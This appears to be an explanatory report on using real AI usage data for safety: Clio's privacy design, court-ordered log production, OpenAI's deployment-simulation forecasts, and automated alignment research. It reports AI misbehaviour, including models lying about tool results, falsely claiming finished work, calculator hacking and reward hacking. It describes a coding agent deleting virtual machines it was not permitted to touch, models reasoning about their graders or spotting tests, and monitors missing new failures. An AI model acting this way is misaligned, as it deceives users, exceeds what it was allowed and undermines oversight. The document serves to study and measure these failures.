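Annamalai and colleagues recovered invented patients' diagnoses from summaries. If the patients were real, those summaries would fail the inference test. Most ordinary clusters probably pass all three tests. Safety results linked to accounts would clearly be personal data for Anthropic.

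The conversations a company analyses usually contain personal data, so it needs a legal basis for processing them even if the resulting summaries are perfectly anonymous. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation are not yet binding, and the EDPB could change them before adopting a final version. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation.

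### When a court asks for the logs

A copyright dispute in New York shows that a developer cannot always decide who sees its stored conversations. The New York Times and other publishers and authors accuse OpenAI of using their work without permission. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had chosen to delete. The obligation to preserve new chats ended that September.

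The news organisations then wanted to examine what ChatGPT had been telling its users. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, they asked for 120 million conversation logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved their work. A magistrate judge rejected this proposal the following month. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying information.

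The court found even unrelated conversations relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers competed with the publishers' work. It called users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered them adequately protected by the limited sample, the removal of identifying information and a protective order governing the use of evidence. It also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls had been wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

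That distinction is reasonable only up to a point, because choosing to tell a chatbot about an illness is different from choosing to tell a newspaper's lawyers. Removing names and addresses may not hide someone's identity if they describe an unusual job, family and illness in one conversation. The protective order therefore matters, because it limits what the recipients may do with the logs.

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and hiding its ability to search for their work (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also claimed that OpenAI had concealed samples of tens of millions of chats for two years and had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). In August, OpenAI denied violating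 the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The case did not arise from usage analysis, but any developer that stores conversations faces the same risk. Clio's privacy layers protect the summaries but not the original conversations on the server. A company that keeps those conversations for safety research may later have to give them to someone else.

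### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Developers normally decide what to ask about their users and which answers to publish. In 2026, Anthropic tested a way to share these decisions with outside researchers without giving them access to conversations. It announced the results in August and said it believed this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

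Three groups took part: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The groups wrote the questions, Anthropic ran Clio, and they received clusters and tallies. Anthropic paid for the runs and gave each group about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up.

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only to protect user privacy and its own confidential information, to catch information that might help people break its rules, and to check the accuracy of the research. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic requested some corrections to how they described Clio, but says the conclusions were the researchers' alone.

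Before sharing the results, staff read every cluster and removed or edited a small share:

| Group | Sample | Clusters affected | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the badly worded question whose results Anthropic withheld. Anthropic left most clusters about misuse in the results, but removed those that described how people got around its safeguards and told the researchers why. This is a sensible precaution, but an outside safety researcher would lose some of the most useful evidence about where the safeguards fail.

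The researchers were less independent than they would have been with direct access. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, helped them word their questions, and made the final decision about which data to share. Its right to protect confidential information could become a serious restriction if it interpreted "confidential" broadly. There is no sign that it did so here, and the low redaction rates are encouraging.

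The early findings are mostly about how people work with Claude. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it unchanged. Misunderstandings were common but often productive, because they led people to explain what they wanted.

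The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These results don't show that Claude should be warmer and disagree less, because cheerful users may prompt warmer replies, and a model that never disagreed would please people whose beliefs it should question.

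METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. In earlier work, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), it used this measure:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

A task that would have taken three hours without AI but took one hour with Claude has a time-savings factor of 3. For the new study, Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared the estimate with the time the work took. Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. Claude's estimates also correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers, but they could still be consistently too high or too low. If Claude always estimated twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every factor would be double its true value. Comparisons between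 models would still work as long as the error was the same for each model.

These early findings are indirectly useful for safety. If people often give Claude tasks that are hard to undo, for example, developers have a reason to test Claude more heavily on those tasks. None of the findings describes a model failure that Anthropic then fixed.

Anthropic said the project was slow by the standards of an AI lab and took a lot of resources. The partnerships began in February, the conversations came from April and May, and the results appeared in August. Anthropic's own staff keep revising their questions on real data, but repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for the researchers. A faster process would need either a safer way to test questions or more trust in the researchers.

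Anthropic released the clusters from all three studies, so other researchers can analyse them. When it announced the project, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up. Anthropic invited more researchers to register interest, but did not say how many further studies it would support or when.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the AI evaluator METR office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data. This arrangement is separate from the usage studies, but it could let METR examine how Anthropic handles safety results linked to accounts, which outsiders cannot judge from published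 clusters.

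## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A developer can roughly forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave by replaying past conversations through it. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In its tests, the forecasts predicted most of the large changes from one model to the next, but several were wrong by a factor of three or more, and one by a factor of 21. Three OpenAI researchers published an early version of the method in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues gave a full account in June 2026.

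### How a replay works

Imagine that Priya had asked ChatGPT about her lease, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its next model would invent clauses more or less often. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. One might be Priya's message that her lease has no clause 14. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to and including that message and drops the rest.
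2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A judge grades every reply against a list of known kinds of misbehaviour, plus anything important that the audit found. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge grades a sample of the model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

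The method is unusual because its fifth step can show that the forecast was wrong. A score on a set of difficult prompts isn't a forecast of real use, so nothing that happens after release can contradict it.

OpenAI's method samples conversations at random because it is meant to show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's stress tests instead use conversations that people submitted as feedback.

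The sample still leaves a lot out. Besides business, API and staff conversations, OpenAI excluded Temporary Chats and any conversation with an attached file. If Priya had uploaded her lease as a PDF, her conversation would have been excluded.

Removing personal details before the replay may also distort the results. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with that model, OpenAI said that its de-identification process might cause false alarms for invented facts, but did not explain how. Perhaps the new model fills in a deleted name, and the judge counts the new name as an invention.

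### Scoring a forecast

Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by the ratio between the forecast and the real rate. For a forecast *f* and a real rate *r*:

multiplicative error = the larger of *f*/*r* and *r*/*f*

Suppose OpenAI forecasts 40 invented clauses per 100,000 replies and the real rate is 60. The error is 60/40, or 1.5. A forecast of 90 would also have an error of 1.5 (90/60), and a perfect forecast would score 1. A ratio suits rare behaviour better than a difference, because being wrong by 10 cases per 100,000 matters a lot if the true number is 5 but hardly at all if it is 300.

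The ratio can't be calculated when a sample contains no cases, because that would mean dividing by zero. The researchers therefore calculate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of cases and *N* is the number of replies. With no cases in 100,000 replies, the rate is about 0.5 per 100,000.

### The test on the GPT-5 models

The main test used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were reasoning models, which OpenAI labels "Thinking". GPT-5 Thinking acted as the judge and checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, but also included needless requests for confirmation.

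OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. It adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show both the successes and the failures:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in real use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
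| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

All the rates are per 100,000 replies. The rate of lying about tools, which covers misreporting what a tool returned, more than tripled. The simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, so a developer with that forecast could have investigated before release. The forecast for emotional reliance would have been falsely reassuring, because the real rate more than doubled.

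In its best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time. That figure represents 12 of 13 predictions, all for harmful content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure in its opening summary without the condition on the size of the change. Across all 27 comparisons of harmful content, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times, or 74%. Predictions based on OpenAI's set of challenging prompts were right 16 times, or 59%.

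A developer can't tell before release which changes will be large, so the 92% overstates how much confidence a single forecast deserves, even if it is reasonable to care more about large changes. The comparison with the challenging prompts is also slightly uneven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, for which every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times.

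When the researchers included dishonesty and the other misbehaviours that the challenging prompts don't cover, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

### A hard baseline to beat

A forecaster can also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. This requires no simulation and worked surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. The median error, calculated from the published rates, was about 1.5 for both methods.

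The simulation was more useful when a category's rate had changed. Its estimate was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This makes sense, because assuming no change can never predict a new problem. A developer could use the simulation to flag possible changes and keep the old rate as its best guess when nothing is flagged.

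The strong correlation between forecasts and real rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, is weaker evidence for the method than it might seem. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Sexual content, for example, occurs far more often than extremism in every model, so using the old rates as forecasts would also produce a high correlation.

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The headline results use the later forecasts. Registering forecasts before looking at the results protects against adjusting them to fit the outcome, but it is a weaker test than predicting before release.

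The earlier forecasts beat the challenging prompts in 7 of 9 categories, which was not statistically significant. After the team corrected an error that had made the prompts look worse, the later forecasts beat them in 6 of 9, which was just significant (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all the versions.

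### Why the forecasts go wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If the simulation were perfect, the replayed replies would contain as much misbehaviour as the real ones.

They often didn't, and this accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they didn't use the same software that runs ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed.

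In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the same kind of check on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. The company now also simulates the old and new models on the same conversations and compares the results. If the simulation makes both models look a third better than they are, the comparison is still correct.

However, OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed so much that it considered a fair comparison impossible. A developer that keeps improving its method will often face this problem, but could avoid it by keeping a copy of the old simulation and judge and running both again after release.

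The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI simulated, were mostly unremarkable. Forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, bad responses to mental health problems would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and false claims of finished work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories, up to about two false findings would be normal, so one or two of the four significant changes OpenAI reported may be noise.

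### Finding calculator hacking

GPT-5.1's calculator hacking is the only example of a new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT that the method could have caught. OpenAI first observed the behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, and their automated audit detected it. They conclude that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release.

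The replayed conversations came from GPT-5, which did not have the habit. The new model still misbehaved when given ordinary requests, so a replay can reveal a mistake that the old model did not make.

This is only one success, and researchers who already know about a problem may recognise it more easily. The habit was also fairly common. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of how well the audit works. A stronger test would train several models with different hidden faults and have a separate team audit them without knowing the faults.

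The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment was unrealistic. OpenAI later found no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This would be more reassuring if OpenAI had shown that its improved simulation reproduces the real rate for GPT-5.4.

### Whether a model notices the replay

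Replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

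The last measure, metagaming, matters because a model that reasons about its grader may behave well only to get a good grade.

The replay rates are slightly lower than the real ones, which seems odd. A commenter in an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggested that tool errors may be the reason. Even in real use, a model may suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has unexpectedly changed.

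A reader in the same discussion asked whether the conversations that make a model suspicious are also the ones that matter most for safety. Averages could hide such a pattern. If only one conversation in 10,000 gave a model the chance to do something seriously harmful, the model could recognise every one of them as a test without noticeably changing its overall rate of suspicion.

The comparison also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies. It might detect that those replies don't sound like its own, and the chat experiment did not test this possibility.

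### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because they may run hundreds of commands, each depending on files or websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to real systems would also be dangerous. A test of whether the model deletes people's data, for example, should not let it delete real data.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model, the tool simulator, supply the results of the agent's commands. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 repeated the final part of each task. The simulator had four sources of help:

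- **The original run.** If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, it can get the same result, including any error.
- **A copy of the code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on this copy without affecting anything else.
- **A database of earlier commands and their results.** This shows what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change them.

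To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one in random order and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulations were perfectly realistic, it would pick the simulated run half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the four sources of help and 49.5% of the time with all of them.

This is an impressive improvement, but GPT-5.4 was also the model behind the simulator, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol and used that model as the judge, the simulations fooled it only 42% of the time. A more capable model is probably better at noticing flaws, so the simulator had not necessarily become worse.

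OpenAI also compared rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks, the rates were close to those in real use, just about within the margin of error. This comparison is better evidence about safety than the guessing game, because a simulation can look realistic and still give an agent fewer chances to do harm.

The results for later models were mixed:

- **GPT-5.5** misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories. In some cases, it acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor, and both models had a rate of 0.01% for serious cases.
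- **GPT-5.6 Sol** took serious actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission.
- **GPT-6 Astra** received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation that OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal tasks.

The finding about GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that the coding forecasts work, because OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. In one of those cases, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. But the Sol forecast was not a pure one, since some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an earlier version of the model.

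OpenAI released the model despite the simulation's results. OpenAI judged that serious cases were still rare, and advised people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. Outside researchers could use the public WildChat dataset instead, if it gives similar results. To find out, Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT.

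Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's own recent conversations, but still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's conversations. Across all five models, the correlation between the WildChat rates and the real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also showed up with WildChat, at a rate similar to the real one, even though people wrote the WildChat messages two or three years earlier.

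An outsider should use these forecasts only for large differences. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less often in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat works worst for predicting problems related to agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour they put in this group, which include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. The exact figure is hard to interpret, because a multiplicative error can't be lower than 1, so an error 37 times larger would have to be at least 37. Yet the average error was only 3.6 across all eight kinds of misbehaviour other than harmful content, including these six. The figure of 37 may come from a different way of averaging, in which one or two huge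 errors dominate. The general conclusion is still plausible, because WildChat contains very few long tasks that involve tools.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge tell a lie from an honest mistake. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for these eight kinds of misbehaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

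A public dataset lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool Anthropic built to test models in invented conversations. For those 11, the ranking based on flagged replies was almost identical to the Petri ranking (correlation 0.973).

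An OpenAI model did the grading, so it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this and report that using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could easily have the same bias. Judges from several companies would be a better check. The agreement with Petri makes a strong bias less likely, though both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as poor instruction following, rather than rare and dangerous ones.

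### Users would have answered differently

A replay stops after one reply, so it can't show what the user would have done next. If the new model invents a different clause, Priya might not notice and might send her landlord a letter that cites it. If it instead reads her message more carefully and asks to see the lease, the rest of the conversation might go much better than the original.

This matters most for harm that builds up over time, as in the delusional conversations Sharma and colleagues studied. A replay of such a conversation contains only the beliefs that the old model encouraged. A more sycophantic model might lead people much further into delusion, in conversations that the sample doesn't contain.

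Williams and colleagues reply that they tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. They don't give details, and the result may not apply to every kind of harm. Simulating several turns also requires a model to play the user, and that model may not react as a lonely or paranoid person would.

Some failures also become visible only through the user's reaction, as when Priya complained about clause 14. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown problems from how people respond. A replay can't reveal these failures because no user reacts to the new reply.

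### New features bring new uses

People may also start different kinds of conversation with a new model. If it can manage a company's accounts and earlier models couldn't, old conversations will contain few requests to do so. Williams and colleagues found that changes in use between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused fairly small errors, and they suggest using the most recent conversations to reduce them further. But they warn that this result doesn't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

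A case at OpenAI shows why that warning matters. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. The company then turned the failures into tests, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. It noted that a test should match the length and mix of tasks in real use. Old conversations can't provide that match if earlier models couldn't be given such long tasks.

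### When the judge is wrong both times

The same judge grades the replayed and the real conversations, which makes the comparison fair but also lets the judge's mistakes cancel out. Suppose a model invents clauses in 100 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge misses 80 of them both before and after release. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 20 per 100,000, giving a perfect error ratio of 1. The published errors therefore measure how well OpenAI can predict the rate of harm its judge will find, which may differ from the true rate.

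Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their rates depends on the judge, and say they used judges that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards. Many of those judges read the model's reasoning, which works only while the reasoning is clear and honest. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Flagged misbehaviour could therefore fall from Sol to Astra partly because the judge misses more of it.

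New kinds of misbehaviour are a particular problem. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents by deleting descriptions of misbehaviour from its instructions, one kind at a time. The monitor still noticed something wrong in 95% of the serious cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases the monitor rates as serious, so they could miss most examples of a new problem. OpenAI says it is adding stages to bring unusual cases to reviewers' attention.

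### Harms too rare to appear

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Larger samples would lower that limit, but they would cost more and still need a judge that can detect the failure.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations had a similar limit. It found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers concluded that none was occurring in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were no more than ten new kinds to find. Calculator hacking provides some support for the first assumption, but the researchers did not test it systematically.

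Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which serious failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sample. For example, if a failure occurs only when people discuss poisons, a developer could replay 100 times as many of those conversations as a random sample would contain and give each one a hundredth of the usual weight. The developer would need far fewer replays to find rare failures, but someone would first have to guess which conversations are risky. OpenAI says developers still need red teaming and other tests designed to provoke the worst behaviour, both for failures that nobody can anticipate and for those that depend on an entirely new ability.

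## Is the feedback fast enough for automated safety research?

Usage analysis is probably fast enough to help automated safety research with failures that are common and easy to define, but it is too slow for harms that build up over months. In automated safety research, AI agents propose, run and assess experiments meant to make AI systems safer. They can try a new fix about once an hour, so their progress depends on how quickly they learn whether the last one worked.

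### Where usage analysis saves time

Of the five stages between a failure and a tested fix, usage analysis saves the most time in detecting the failure and measuring whether the fix worked.

| Stage | Documented time | What usage analysis can save |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people meet the failure | Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery straight away | Nothing, unless a replay reveals the failure before release |
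| Someone detects it | 3 days for GPT-4o, several weeks for Claude's server fault | Weeks or more, if users have no reason to complain |
| The developer diagnoses the cause | 8 days to a tentative explanation for GPT-4o | Some time, by showing where the failure is most common |
| The developer makes a fix | 15 weeks to a durable fix for GPT-4o | A little, by suggesting what to put in new training data |
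| The developer checks the fix | Less than a month for OpenAI's update of October 2025 | A lot, once a reliable classifier exists |

Most of these times come from cases in which complaints, rather than usage analysis, revealed the problem. The dates of Anthropic's studies give a rough idea of how long usage analysis takes. Its study of personal guidance appeared less than two months after the earliest conversations it used. Its disempowerment study was much slower and detected a rise in worrying conversations at least five months after the rise began.

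Measuring a known failure is quicker, because once staff have tested a yes-or-no question about invented lease clauses, they can ask it about a new sample every week. This costs less than $1,000 per million conversations at Clio's 2024 prices.

A weekly figure can still mislead, because rates of misbehaviour change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. If invented clauses fell by a fifth in the week after a fix, the fix might be the cause, or fewer people might have asked about leases. Running the old and new models on the same conversations would distinguish these explanations.

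This kind of analysis helps less with diagnosis. Clio can show that Claude gives in to users most often in conversations about relationships, but not which part of its training caused this. Engineers have to compare versions of the model or undo changes one at a time to find the cause. Privacy controls can also slow engineers down, as happened during Claude's faults in August 2025.

New questions also take time to develop. Anthropic's teams reword their questions over weeks, and its pilot with outside researchers ran from February to August, partly because of privacy reviews. But most of this delay occurs only once per question, because researchers can rerun a question that already works without changing it. Usage analysis is therefore much faster for following a known problem than for investigating a new one.

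### How many attempts fit into a month

Suppose a team has 30 days to fix a failure and must finish checking each fix before trying the next. The number of attempts it can make is 30 divided by the days each attempt takes, rounded down. The table compares three kinds of check. The second column of results adds two days to each attempt for finding the fix.

| Check | Length of check | Attempts if only the check takes time | Attempts if each fix also takes 2 days |
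|---|---|---|---|
| A trial like the one by OpenAI and MIT | 28 days | 1 | 1 |
| A weekly sample of real use | 7 days (assumption) | 4 | 3 |
| A replay of past conversations | 1 day (assumption) | 30 | 10 |

The week and the day are illustrative assumptions, not published run times. As the check gets shorter, the other stages take up a larger share of the time for each attempt. If every attempt also needed a week of privacy review, even the one-day replay would allow only three attempts.

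With the weekly sample, the team must also release each attempted fix before it can see how people use it. If three of four attempts make the model worse, real users will get all three. A replay doesn't expose anyone to the new model. It can also test 20 versions at once, although the team can't use the results from one version to improve another in the same batch.

How long a check takes also depends on how common the failure is. Suppose a fix halves the failure rate, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The team needs about 150 replies from each model if the rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, but about 470,000 from each if it falls from 0.01% to 0.005%. A replay can therefore give quick feedback on sycophancy in relationship advice, but feedback on a harm this rare needs thousands of times as much computing.

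### Harms that take months to appear

Some harms develop too slowly for any of these checks to catch. For example, a widower might talk to a chatbot most evenings. In January, he mentions plans with friends. By June, he has stopped seeing them and says the chatbot is all he needs. None of his conversations looks alarming on its own, so the harm becomes visible only when someone compares them.

Clio can't make that comparison. Anthropic draws a separate random sample for each study, partly because this makes it harder to identify someone by combining results. If Daniel has 20 conversations a month and each monthly study includes one conversation in 100, his chance of appearing in all six samples is about one in 27,000. Even then, the results wouldn't show that the six conversations came from the same man.

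Separate samples can show how common a problem is each month but not how long it lasts for each person. Suppose 2% of users show signs of dependence in both January and June. The same people may have been dependent for six months, or each person may have recovered within weeks while others became dependent. The first possibility is much more worrying, but both produce the same figures.

To tell them apart, a developer has to link each person's conversations, as OpenAI did in its study with MIT, which reduces privacy somewhat. As a compromise, a program in a restricted environment could calculate each person's trend and report only how many people were getting worse, but the developer would still have to keep linked records for months. Anthropic keeps chats for only 30 days when people refuse to let it train on them, so it couldn't run a six-month study of those people's conversations, and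 people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

More computing power doesn't speed up feedback on harms that develop slowly. If dependence takes six months to develop, a direct test of a fix takes at least six months. A developer could test sooner if it found an early sign that predicted the later harm. For example, people who say in their first fortnight that they prefer the chatbot to their friends might be more likely to become isolated. But someone would first have to run the long study to confirm the link. The sign might also stop predicting isolation once developers trained models to reduce it, since a chatbot could discourage people from saying such things without making them any less isolated.

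### What automated researchers need from a measure

Automated researchers need a measure that they can run whenever they like, that tracks real harm, and whose score they can't easily improve without making the model safer. Current measures meet only some of these requirements.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, can run in minutes. But a better score may be weak evidence of better behavior in real use. OpenAI's own set of difficult prompts predicted the direction of large changes about as well as chance.

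Replays are closer to real use, and a developer's agents could run them at will. OpenAI describes the main expense as building the infrastructure, which is done once. After that, the method can reuse the same conversations and judges, and wider coverage takes more computing rather than more manual work. Accuracy may be a problem, because the typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and a fix that cut a failure's rate by a third would change it by the same factor. Comparing two models on the same conversations should cancel some of the error, but probably not all.

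A new sample of real use measures harm most directly, although a judge still has to recognise the harm. Agents can't run this check at will, because each new version has to be released first. It would be sensible to let agents search with quick tests, replay real conversations through the best few models, and check the model the developer chooses with data collected after its release.

### Agents that fixed ten known failures

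Automated researchers have already made progress with the quick tests. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that reduces known failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

The broadest test came in August 2026, from researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to fix. The researchers chose problems that others had studied widely and that a released model could plausibly have, rather than finding them through usage analysis.

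| Failure | What the model does wrong | The final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback from the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | New kinds of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a text it is processing | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | Text-based games the agents had not trained on |
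| Deception | States something it knows to be false | New reasons to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European privacy law |
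| Reward hacking | Pursues a high score instead of what the user wants | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
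2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not change its explanation afterwards.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or training on test data.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the new model and posted the result for all five agents.

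The program measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

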